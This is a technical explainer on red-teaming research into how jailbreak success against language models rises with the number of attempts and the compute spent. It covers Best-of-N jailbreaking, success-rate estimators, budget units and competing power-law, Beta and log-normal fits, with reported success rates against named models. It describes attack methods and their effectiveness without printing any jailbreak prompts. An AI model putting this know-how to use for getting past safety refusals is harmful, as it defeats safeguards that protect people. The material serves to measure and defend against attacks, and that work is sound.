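# How attack success against language models grows with attempts and inference budget

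## What an attack success curve measures

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with malware or chemical weapons. But a request that fails once may succeed later, because a model draws each response partly at random and small changes in wording can change its answer. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) measured this on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model complied with 0.6% of a set of harmful requests when asked once in plain wording, 41% when the attack could submit 100 randomly altered versions of each request, and 78% at 10,000 versions.

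An attack success curve plots the share of successful requests against the attacker's budget. Its shape matters because testers can rarely test at the budgets they worry about. For example, in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues tried to predict success after as many as 1,000 attempts from 1 to 100 samples per problem. Two formulas can give similar predictions over the measured range but very different ones beyond it.

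### Jailbreaks, judges and success rates

A jailbreak is an input designed to get around a model's safety measures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally, starting from a base harmful prompt that expresses the attacker's goal. An attack transforms that prompt, for instance by adding a suffix or encoding the text, and submits the result to the target model. A judge then scores the response as 1 for success or 0 for failure. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or a second language model, and it only approximates the verdict an ideal expert would give. The choice of judge can change the result substantially. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 responses from Llama 2-7B to each of 50 requests. A phrase list scored the attack at 100%, while a language-model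 judge scored it at 50%.

The attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, is the share of harmful requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. The failure rate is 1 minus ASR@N. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because the figure counts requests, not attacks, so a method can raise its score by making more attempts. They re-examined a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat in which one method scored 89% with 392 responses per request to choose from, and another scored 31% with one. If each attempt on a request has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%, so the gap between the scores does not show which method is stronger.

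### Estimating the curve from samples

Suppose a tester draws n responses to one request and the judge passes s of them. The tester wants ASR@k for some k no larger than n. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n responses, and C(n − s, k) of those picks contain only failures. The estimate is therefore

ASR@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k),

which equals 1 when fewer than k responses failed. Averaging over requests gives the figure for a whole benchmark. The formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), where it measures how often at least one of k programs passes its tests.

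With 10 responses and 2 successes, the combinatorial formula estimates ASR@3 as 1 − 56/120, or 53%. This estimator is unbiased. Plugging the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows that this shortcut is too low on average. It is too low because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so random errors in p inflate the estimated failure rate more than they deflate it. For large n the binomial coefficients become unwieldy, and *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code* (2022) gives an equivalent formula, 1 minus the product of (1 − k/i) for i from n − s + 1 to n. In the example the product is (1 − 3/9)(1 − 3/10), or 0.467, which again gives 53%.

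The estimator works only for k up to n, so any value for a larger k is an extrapolation. It also assumes independent draws, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states, so it doesn't apply to search attacks, which use earlier responses, scores or gradients to choose the next attempt. The tester must also fix n in advance. If sampling instead stops at the first success, s is always 1 and the estimate of ASR@1 is one divided by the number of attempts made. For a request with a true success probability of 1%, that estimate averages nearly 5%.

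A simpler count suits search attacks. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) runs each attack once per request, up to a maximum budget, and records the call at which it first succeeds. ASR@b is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded by call b. This method doesn't require attempts to be independent, but it uses only one run per request. With either method, all points on the curve come from the same data, so their errors are correlated, and a smooth curve is weaker evidence for a formula than it looks.

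### What counts as budget

Studies plot attack success against at least six quantities. Repeated samples are fresh responses to the same request, reworded or not. Shots are example exchanges placed in the prompt to set a pattern for the model to follow. Search steps are rounds of an algorithm that refines the attack prompt. Target calls count every response from the model under attack, tokens count the text that model reads and writes, and floating-point operations (FLOPs) count the arithmetic used in the whole attack.

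These units do not convert at a fixed rate. In the benchmark of Nguyen and colleagues, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search attack that uses the model's gradients to optimise a suffix, ran for 250 steps with 512 candidates per step. That makes 128,000 candidate suffixes, but the attack submitted only one final response per request for judging. Measured in judged responses, this counts as one attempt, the same as typing the request once.

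Counting steps also obscures how much computation an attack uses. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) plots success against the refinement steps of TAP, an attack in which a second language model grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts. Against Fable 5, 247 of the 477 successes came at the first step. These successes were not necessarily immediate, because one step of a tree search can contain several calls to the target model, and each call also needs work from the attacker's own model.

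"Samples" can mean either prompt variants or the completions drawn from each variant. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) counts the two separately and treats attack success as a function of both. Completions of the same variant can share one pass over the prompt, but each new variant requires another pass.

FLOPs are the obvious candidate for a common unit of attack effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) adds up those used by the target's forward passes, any gradient computations, the attacker's model and the judge, and argues that the total, unlike running time, does not depend on hardware or batching. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) uses a common approximation of two operations per model parameter per token for a forward pass and twice that for a backward pass. It also notes that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks counts as a zero-FLOP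 attack, because the effort of finding them is not included.

He and colleagues prefer to count calls to the target model. Outsiders cannot observe the FLOPs of a closed model, and a provider may suspend an account that sends many harmful queries, so calls run out first. In their data, which attack does better can depend on the number of calls. They compared TAP with Best-of-N, which submits randomly altered versions of a request until one works, against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% at 5 calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% at 100. Counting target calls leaves out the attacker's own model use, though, and the attack that needed the fewest target calls on average also made many calls to the attacker's model.

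The unit on the effort axis of an attack success curve can change the conclusion drawn from the same data. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked models of many sizes, mostly on classification tasks. Attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers of search steps to reach a given success rate, which suggests that size gave little protection. But the larger models always took more FLOPs to attack, because each step queries a larger network.

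Whether the curve's shape also changes depends on how total compute grows with the number of attempts. If every attempt uses the same compute, switching from attempts to FLOPs only shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis. If total compute grows as N to the power g, every slope on that axis is divided by g. For example, when an attacker resends a lengthening conversation at each turn, the total number of tokens processed grows roughly as the square of the number of turns, so the curve is half as steep when plotted against tokens as against turns.

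### The curve for a single request

Take one request and suppose that each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For p = 0.01, this gives 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 459. On a linear axis, each further attempt adds less than the one before, so the curve is not S-shaped.

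On a logarithmic axis, the same curve is S-shaped. It stays near zero at first, reaches 10% after about 10.5 attempts and 90% after about 229, then flattens near 100%. The ratio of those two attempt counts is log(0.1)/log(0.9), or about 22, for any p. A request ten times harder has the same curve shifted right by about a factor of ten, and each curve is steepest near N = 1/p. Even a single request therefore produces an S-shape, with no threshold in the model or learning by the attacker.

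If measured success rises from a tenth to nine tenths of its maximum while the budget grows by a factor clearly smaller than 22, independent attempts at fixed odds cannot explain the rise. Averaging over a benchmark's requests, which have different values of p, cannot explain it either, because averaging can only widen the range of budgets over which success rises. Something must be raising the odds as the budget grows. This is expected for a search attack, where the probability of failure is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)⋯ and each p is the chance of success at that attempt given that all earlier ones failed.

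### Candidate shapes and the axes that straighten them

Every proposed formula except the step becomes a straight line on some pair of axes. In the table, F is the failure rate, B is a budget in any unit, A is a ceiling that may lie below 100%, and the remaining letters are constants to fit.

| Shape | Formula | Straight line when plotting |
|---|---|---|
| Power law in the failure rate | F = a·N^(−b) | log F against log N |
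| Power law in −log ASR | −log ASR = a·N^(−b) | log(−log ASR) against log N |
| Exponential | F = (1 − p)^N | log F against N |
| Saturating exponential | ASR = A·(1 − e^(−B/t)) | log(A − ASR) against B |
| Logistic | ASR = c·B^m / (1 + c·B^m) | logit ASR against log B |
| Log-linear | ASR = u + v·log B | ASR against log B |
| Step | ASR near 0 below a threshold, near A above it | none |

The exponent b in a power law measures how quickly the failure rate falls as attempts increase. With b = 0.3, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to halve the failure rate, however many it has already made. If the failure rate falls exponentially, halving it takes a fixed number of extra attempts, which is 69 when each attempt has a success probability of p = 0.01. If the log-log plot bends, its slope at each budget still gives a local exponent, which is constant only if the power law holds.

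*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) fits a saturating exponential to success scores plotted against FLOPs. If the ceiling A is 100% and the budget is measured in attempts, this is the same as the single-request curve. The plot is a straight line only if A is correct, and A is hard to estimate from data that stop before the curve flattens.

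Howe and colleagues used the logistic form, in which the logit, the logarithm of ASR/(1 − ASR), rises linearly with the log of the budget B, with slope m. They show that this form contains a power law at each end. Success grows as B^m while it is rare, and failure shrinks as B^(−m) once failure is rare. At high success rates, a logistic curve is therefore almost indistinguishable from a power law in the failure rate. Between 20% and 80% success, it stays within two percentage points of log-linear growth, which is an equal gain for every tenfold increase in budget. Log-linear growth cannot continue indefinitely, since it would eventually pass 100%. When m is very large, the logistic curve approaches a step.

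The two power laws in the table are easy to confuse. Hughes and colleagues fitted theirs to −log ASR, not the failure rate F. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) link the two quantities in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using the fact that −log(1 − F), with natural logarithms, is approximately F when F is small. At 99% success, −log ASR is 0.0101 and the failure rate is 0.01. At 50% they are 0.69 and 0.5, and at 10% they are 2.30 and 0.9. The failure rate cannot exceed 1, but −log ASR grows without limit as success approaches zero, so the same data can follow a power law in one quantity and deviate from a power law in the other.

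The exponent also depends on whether the power law describes −log ASR or the failure rate (1 − ASR). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ASR rises from 41% at 100 attempts to 78% at 10,000, which corresponds to an average exponent of about 0.28 for −log ASR but about 0.21 for the failure rate.

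## The case for a power law in repeated sampling

The evidence for a power law begins with the Best-of-N attack, which Hughes and colleagues published in December 2024. The attack needs no access to the model's internals. Each attempt makes new changes to the original request, such as shuffling letters or changing capitals, without using the results of earlier attempts.

### What the Best-of-N experiments found

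Hughes and colleagues took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and allowed up to 10,000 text attempts on each. They also ran up to 7,200 attempts with images, varying the font and colour of the request, and with audio, varying features such as speed, pitch and background noise. GPT-4o judged the responses, and people reviewed every response it flagged. The attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 89% with text and 56% with images, and about 71% with audio on the model's speech version. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper, they report that the attack also works against reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These success rates are for models from 2024, but later work on how success grows with attempts still starts from this experiment.

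In all three media, the negative logarithm of the attack success rate (ASR) fell roughly along a straight line against the number of attempts (N) on log-log axes, so Hughes and colleagues fitted the power law −log ASR = a·N^(−b). The table gives their measured text results and the slope of −log ASR over each tenfold increase in attempts, calculated from those results. The last column gives the exponent that Schaeffer and colleagues later fitted to the same experiments.

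| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 | Slope, 100 to 1,000 | Slope, 1,000 to 10,000 | Fitted b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.492 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.448 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.312 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.303 |
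| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.256 |

For four of the six models, the slope changes by no more than 0.02 between the two ranges. The curve for Claude 3 Opus flattens, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to errors by the judge, GPT-4o. Some runs stopped when GPT-4o wrongly marked a response as a successful attack. Reviewers later relabelled those responses as failures, but nobody resumed the runs. Llama 3 8B is the only model without a fitted exponent, and it is missing from the table because its failures fell faster than any power law.

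Hughes and colleagues describe the exponent b as consistent across many models, with most of the variation in the constant a. The exponents still differ enough that halving −log ASR takes about 4 times as many attempts at b = 0.492 and about 15 times as many at b = 0.256. The fits are also less exact than the straight lines make them look. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted gives an attack success rate of 82% at 10,000 attempts, while the measured rate is 78%.

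A straight line in log N, where N is the number of attempts, describes the Gemini 1.5 Flash results about as well as a power law does. The attack success rate rose 23 percentage points from 100 to 1,000 attempts and 22 points from 1,000 to 10,000. Hughes and colleagues also report that the number of attempts needed to break a request was roughly log-uniform, meaning that about as many requests broke between 10 and 100 attempts as between 100 and 1,000. Taken literally, that implies a straight line. The two formulas would differ noticeably only at larger budgets. Extrapolated to 100,000 attempts, the straight line gives 85% and the power law 79%.

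### What stopping at the first success does to the curve

The attack on each request ended as soon as one attempt succeeded, so for each broken request the data show little more than which attempt broke it. To estimate success at smaller budgets, Hughes and colleagues resampled each request's record of failures and success in random order many times and averaged the results.

This resampling makes the curve too high everywhere except at its right-hand end. If an attack first succeeded at attempt n, reshuffling its n attempts is equally likely to put that success in any position. The reshuffled attack therefore has an N/n chance of succeeding within the first N attempts, even though the real attack had not succeeded by then. If failures follow a power law with exponent b, the true failure rate in the middle of the curve is about 1 + b times the resampled one, or 1.4 times when b = 0.4. The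 factor is roughly constant there, so it doesn't change the slope. But it shrinks to 1 at the last attempt, so the slopes from 1,000 to 10,000 in the table are probably too low.

Schaeffer and colleagues add that the attempts ran in batches of 60, which makes it harder to tell how independent the attempts were. They treat both complications as a second-order correction. They estimate the exponent in two ways, from the curve and from the spread of single-attempt success probabilities. The two estimates agree less closely on this data than on mathematics problems, which they suspect is due to the sampling procedure.

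### Why a power law is surprising

If each attempt at a single request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N. This chance falls exponentially with N, which is much faster than any power law. At p = 0.01, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts cuts it from 37% to 0.004%. Over the same range, a power law N^(−b) with b = 0.4 falls only by a factor of 2.5. Schaeffer and colleagues asked how a benchmark can follow a power law when each request in it follows an exponential.

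They first plotted each request separately and found exponential curves in the jailbreak data and in an earlier dataset of language models attempting 128 math problems. These plots are weaker evidence than they look, because the standard estimator uses only the number of successes among n attempts, not their order, and returns a nearly exponential curve for almost any such count.

The design of the attack gives a better reason to accept the exponential. Each attempt draws a new alteration and a new response, independently of earlier attempts. Some versions of a request do work much better than others. When Hughes and colleagues re-sent text prompts that had succeeded once, the prompts succeeded again about 30% of the time on average, far more often than a fresh version of a hard request would. But because the attack picks a new version at random each time, every attempt has the same chance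 of success, p, which is the average over all versions.

The power law must therefore come from differences between requests. Hughes and colleagues found that these differences are large and fairly stable. They ranked the requests by the number of attempts needed to break them, and the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. Rankings from repeat runs on GPT-4o mini correlated at 0.78 and 0.86, so the ranking varies between runs even on the same model.

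### How exponentials average to a power law

Let f(p) be the density of single-attempt success probabilities across requests, so that the share of requests between two values of p is the area under f between them. The failure rate of the whole benchmark is the average of the individual failure probabilities:

F(N) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp.

In the simplest case, requests are spread evenly between p = 0 and p = 1, so f(p) = 1 and the integral equals 1/(N + 1). The probability that all N attempts fail still falls exponentially for each request, but the average across requests falls as a power law with exponent 1.

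For the general result, suppose that near p = 0 the density has the form

f(p) ≈ C·p^(b−1),

where C and b are positive constants. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this is enough to produce a power law with exponent b. The argument has four steps.

1. Easy requests stop mattering. Choose any small fixed value δ. Requests with p above δ contribute at most (1 − δ)^N to the failure rate, which vanishes exponentially as N grows. Only the density near zero can produce a power law.

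2. Near zero, e^(−Np) can replace (1 − p)^N. The logarithm of 1 − p is −p − p²/2 − …, so the two expressions differ by a factor of about e^(−Np²/2). The requests that still matter have p of around 1/N, where this factor is close to 1.

3. The failure rate is now approximately C·∫ p^(b−1) e^(−Np) dp, from 0 to δ. Substitute u = Np, so that p = u/N and dp = du/N. The powers of N combine to give

   F(N) ≈ C·N^(−b)·∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du.

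   The upper limit of the integral is now Nδ, which grows without bound. The integral therefore approaches a constant, the gamma function Γ(b), which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. This leaves

   F(N) ≈ C·Γ(b)·N^(−b).

4. Once failures are rare, −log ASR is approximately equal to F, so it follows the same power law.

The failure rate after N attempts is roughly the share of requests whose success probability per attempt is below 1/N. Integrating the density shows that the share with success probability below x is about (C/b)·x^b. Setting x = 1/N and comparing with step 3 shows that the failure rate is this share multiplied by Γ(b + 1), which is between 0.88 and 1 when b is below 1. If b = 0.4, the share of requests below a given p shrinks by a factor of 2.5 each time p becomes ten times smaller, so the failure rate shrinks by the same factor each time N becomes ten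 times larger.

The remaining requests also become harder to break as the attack goes on, because the easy ones break first. Among requests still unbroken after N attempts, the average probability that the next attempt succeeds is about b/N. That attempt therefore breaks about a fraction b/N of them, so the unbroken share falls as N^(−b). The decline would be exponential only if that fraction stayed constant.

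Whether averaging over different requests gives a power law depends on how many of them have a success probability close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues work through distributions in which no request has a success probability below some minimum, including uniform and log-uniform distributions above it. In both of these cases, the average failure rate eventually falls exponentially, at a speed set by the hardest requests.

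### The converse theorem

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the result in the other direction. If −log ASR approaches A·N^(−b) as N grows, then the density near zero must approach

f(p) ≈ (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1).

The failure rate after N attempts depends mainly on requests whose success probability p per attempt is around 1/N. Measuring failure at larger budgets therefore reveals the density at smaller values of p, and only a density proportional to p^(b−1) gives the right exponent at every budget. The theorem requires that the density not oscillate wildly near zero and that no group of requests have p exactly zero. If there were such a group, the failure rate would level off at its share of the benchmark.

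Together, the two theorems imply that a power law in attempts is equivalent to a power law in the number of very hard requests. They do not explain why benchmarks contain requests in those proportions. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to notice and report tidy patterns. Neither reason implies that a different set of requests would have the same exponent.

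Both theorems also describe the limit of large N, whereas the experiments stop at 10,000 attempts. By then, only 18 of the 159 requests had yet to succeed on GPT-4o and 8 on GPT-4o mini, so the far end of each curve depends on few requests. Other distributions of difficulty, such as a log-normal one, can look much like a power law over a limited range, and *Escaping Alignment* argues that the success rate does not follow a clean power law.

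### The Beta law

To use the mixture theorem for calculation, one needs a specific distribution for p. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, chose the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. They call their method SABER. The density is

f(p) = p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

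where α controls how many requests lie near p = 0, β controls how many lie near p = 1, and B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β) makes the total area equal to 1. The average single-attempt success probability is α/(α + β).

This choice makes the integral easy. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises the power of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the result is another Beta integral:

F(N) = B(α, β + N)/B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·[Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)].

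For large N, the second bracket approaches N^(−α), which gives the law

F(N) ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α).

The exponent is α, and β affects only the constant in front. This agrees with the general theorem because the Beta density is proportional to p^(α−1) near zero.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations. With these values, the average request succeeds 9% of the time on a single attempt, and the constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69. The table uses the exact formulas to compare this benchmark with a benchmark of 100 requests that all have p = 0.09.

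| Attempts N | ASR, Beta with α = 0.4, β = 4 | Failure rate, same Beta | Failure rate, every p = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 90.9% | 91% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 59.3% | 39% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 26.4% | 0.008% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 10.6% | effectively 0 |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | 4.2% | effectively 0 |

The two benchmarks look the same to a tester who tries each request once. After 100 attempts at each request, the tester has still failed on about a quarter of the mixed benchmark but has almost certainly succeeded on all 100 requests in the uniform one. The difference comes from the hard tail, the requests with success probabilities close to zero. In the mixed benchmark, 30% of requests have a success probability below 1 in 100, 12% below 1 in 1,000, and nearly 5% below 1 in 10,000.

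The simplified power law fails at small N. At N = 1 it gives a failure rate of 169%, and at N = 10 it gives 67% instead of 59%. Feng and colleagues correct this by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which is N + 3.7 in this example. The corrected formula gives 59.3% at N = 10, which matches the exact answer to one decimal place.

The example also helps explain why Hughes and colleagues saw straight lines even where most requests still failed, a range that the mixture theorem doesn't cover. Between successive rows of the table, the slope of the failure rate rises from 0.19 to 0.35, 0.39 and then 0.40. The slope of −log ASR over the same steps is 0.43, 0.47, 0.43 and 0.41. Plotting −log ASR therefore gives a nearly straight line from the first attempt, but its slope is higher than the true exponent of 0.4. If a model's success rate stays near 50%, as Gemini 1.5 Pro's does, the fitted exponent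 may not describe its hardest requests.

### Testing the Beta law on jailbreak data

Feng and colleagues tested the law on the same 159 HarmBench requests, using 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 independent attempts on every request without stopping at the first success, which avoids the main problem with the earlier experiment. The Beta distribution passed their goodness-of-fit test in 9 of the 12 combinations, with fitted α between 0.15 and 1.44. One of the other three was borderline, and Feng and colleagues attribute the poor fits either to borderline test values or to unusually many requests with success probabilities near 0 or 1.

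Passing the test means only that the 159 requests did not clearly contradict the Beta shape. The exponent depends on requests with success rates near zero, and these are the hardest to measure, even with 10,000 attempts. Still, using 100 attempts per request, a version of the formula predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points.

The fitted exponents depend on the judge as well as the target model. When random text alterations were used against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same requests, α was 0.81 with HarmBench's own classifier as judge and 0.54 with GPT-4.1-mini. Feng and colleagues therefore treat α and β as properties of the chosen requests under a given attack, target and judge. Altering the request also matters, since Hughes and colleagues found that resending it unaltered gave a much shallower curve. When they also turned off randomness in the model's sampling,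 the curve was flat for every text model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Why the better attack can change with the budget

An attack can succeed more often on the first attempt and still have a lower exponent. Feng and colleagues found such a case against GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's classifier as judge. They compared random text alterations with ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes. ADV-LLM did better on a single attempt, but the random alterations had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

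The fitted Beta distributions show how this happens. ADV-LLM has α = 0.16 and β = 0.44, which gives 27% success on a single attempt. Random alterations have α = 0.37 and β = 2.14, which gives 15%. Because both of ADV-LLM's parameters are below 1, its success probabilities are concentrated near 0 and 1, so the attack works almost immediately on many requests and hardly ever on many others. According to the fits, about 26% of requests have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt under ADV-LLM, compared with 11% under random alterations.

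In general, two attacks with failure rates c₁·N^(−α₁) and c₂·N^(−α₂) cross where these are equal, at

N = (c₂/c₁)^(1/(α₂ − α₁)).

With the fitted values, this gives a crossing at about 12 attempts, while the exact Beta formula gives about 9. Beyond the crossing, the attack with the larger exponent has the lower failure rate. In this example, the ratio of the higher failure rate to the lower one grows by a factor of 10^0.21, or about 1.6, with every tenfold increase in attempts.

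Feng and colleagues say at one point that a small α means risk grows rapidly with N, but their formula implies the opposite. Under the leading formula, reaching 95% success takes about 6,000 attempts per request with random alterations and about 20 million with ADV-LLM.

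## The case that the exponent drifts

Under the Beta law, the exponent settles at one value once N is large. In *Escaping Alignment*, published in September 2026, Marco Biroli of the University of Chicago argues instead that the local exponent, the slope of the failure rate on log-log axes at a given budget, keeps growing roughly with the logarithm of N. Both accounts average exponential curves over requests of different difficulty, but they differ in how quickly very hard requests become rare.

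### A barrier for each request and each alteration

Biroli borrows the model from the physics of particles escaping over energy barriers, where the chance of escape falls exponentially with the height of the barrier. An attempt succeeds if the response crosses from safe to unsafe text, which happens with probability

p = exp(−α − η/T).

Here α is the request's baseline barrier, which stays the same however the attacker alters the request. (It is unrelated to the α of the Beta distribution.) Each random alteration adds its own barrier, η. T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Because η is never negative, no alteration can have a success probability above exp(−α).

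For any one request, η follows an exponential distribution with mean h, so low barriers are the most common. Biroli assumes that α and log h are Gaussian across requests and may be correlated. Five constants then describe a model under a given attack: the means and spreads of α and log h, and the correlation between them.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, a typical request has α = 2.14 and h of about 8. At T = 1, even the best possible alteration succeeds only 12% of the time, and one with a barrier of average height succeeds about 4 times in 100,000. The success rate averaged over all alterations is still 1.3%, because the few with very low barriers produce nearly all the successes. Before instruction tuning, the same model has a typical α of only 0.56, and about half of all attempts succeed.

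### Why the success probabilities are log-normal

In a Best-of-N attack, a request's single-attempt success probability is the average of p over alterations. The average of exp(−η/T) for an exponential distribution with mean h is 1/(1 + h/T), which gives

average p = exp(−α) / (1 + h/T).

The effective barrier E is minus the logarithm of this average:

E = α + log(1 + h/T).

The baseline term is Gaussian by assumption. The other term is close to log h − log T, which is also Gaussian, when h is much larger than T, and close to zero when h is much smaller. Between these extremes it curves only gently, so E stays roughly Gaussian, with some mean μ and standard deviation σ. A request's success probability is exp(−E), so it is roughly log-normal, meaning that its logarithm is roughly Gaussian.

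The share of requests with a success probability below x is the share with E above log(1/x). Making x ten times smaller raises that threshold by 2.3. Under a power law, each such step shrinks the share by the same factor. Under a Gaussian, each step shrinks it by a larger factor than the step before, because the log of the density falls with the square of the distance from the mean. The table compares the Gaussian fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (μ = 4.40, σ = 1.76) with the Beta distribution from the earlier example.

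| Success probability below | Share of requests, log-normal | Share of requests, Beta with α = 0.4, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.7% | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.31% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% | 1.9% |

The Beta share falls by a factor of about 2.5 at each step, while the log-normal share falls by factors of about 6, then 25, then 120. A log-normal tail eventually drops below any power of x. By the converse theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues, a power law in attempts requires a power law in the number of very hard requests, so the log-normal case cannot produce an exact power law.

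### How fast the exponent grows

The failure rate at N is approximately the average of exp(−N·e^(−E)) over the Gaussian distribution of E. Easy requests add almost nothing to this average and extremely hard ones are too rare to matter, so most of it comes from a band of difficulty in between. Expanding around the peak of that band gives

F(N) ≈ exp(−(W² + 2W)/(2σ²)) / √(1 + W),

where W is the number that solves W·e^W = σ²·N·e^(−μ). Asmussen, Jensen and Rojas-Nandayapa (2014), in *Exponential Family Techniques for the Lognormal Left Tail*, give the same expression for use in financial risk calculations, and they show that its relative error vanishes as N grows. Differentiating the logarithm of F gives the slope at each budget:

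local exponent = W/σ² + W/(2(1 + W)²).

For large N the right-hand term disappears and W grows almost as fast as log N, so the exponent grows like (log N)/σ², more slowly when the spread σ is larger. Each tenfold increase in N eventually adds about 0.74 to the exponent when σ = 1.76, but only 0.14 when σ = 4. At σ = 4, a tester could easily mistake the curve for a power law.

The exponent could also drift downward. Kazdan and colleagues consider a failure rate that is the sum of two power laws, one that starts large and falls steeply and another that starts small and falls slowly. The steep term dominates at first and the shallow one later, so the local exponent falls with N. A tester who fits a line to small budgets would then overestimate success at large ones, whereas under Biroli's law they would underestimate it.

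### What the experiment measured

Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received the full test, which used 400 harmful requests from the public AdvBench set. Biroli drew 100 alterations of each request and 300 completions of each alteration, or 12 million completions per model. A separate run then used 10,000 new alterations per request, with one completion each. The other three models were tested on 100 requests, with 40 alterations of each.

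Most of the alterations were random noise added to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the request's words inside the model. An attacker needs the model's weights to do this. Biroli set the noise level for each model so that the median request succeeded on 1% to 5% of attempts. The main judge was Granite Guardian, a 2-billion-parameter safety classifier, and HarmBench's classifier served as a check.

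The five constants describe the smaller budgets well. Over a grid of up to 100 alterations and 100 completions, they reproduced the measured success rates with an average error of 3.6 percentage points. Fitting each request separately, with 800 constants in total, reduced the error only to 3.4 points. The effective barriers measured on the grid correlated with those from the separate run at 0.85 for the 3B model and 0.96 for the 7B model, so they are a fairly stable property of each request.

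On the 3B model under Granite's labels, the local exponent rose from 0.1 at N = 2 to above 2 at N between 100 and 1,000, with no sign of a plateau. This is Biroli's main result, but neither end of that range gives strong evidence against a power law. At very small N, the failure rate is about 1 minus N times the average success probability, so the exponent starts near zero whatever the distribution of difficulty. The hardest of the 400 requests still succeeded about once in 111 attempts, so beyond that budget that request increasingly determines the curve, which is enough to make the exponent rise sharply. Biroli's tests on subsets of the requests support this explanation, while the Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* treats exponential decay as a separate regime caused by stronger attacks.

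The exponent can also rise initially under the Beta law. With the small-N correction of Feng and colleagues, the local exponent is about α·N/(N + c), where c = β + (α − 1)/2. In their example, with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the exponent reaches 90% of its final value by N = 33. The two laws differ in whether the exponent continues to rise after that.

The 7B model is a cleaner test, because no single request accounts for more than half of the remaining failures until N = 5,000. The table gives its measured local exponents under both judges. The log-normal column comes from the formula above, using the values fitted under Granite. The Beta column shows the Beta curve that matches the Granite measurements at N = 30 and N = 3,000.

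| N | Measured, Granite | Log-normal formula, Granite | Beta matched at both ends, Granite | Measured, HarmBench | Biroli's fitted law, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 1.21 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Under both judges, each roughly threefold increase in N added between 0.11 and 0.16 to the exponent. An exponent that follows log N would grow this steadily. The matched Beta curve rises too early and then flattens. It also needs a β of about 52, while Feng and colleagues found that β is usually below 2 for common attacks.

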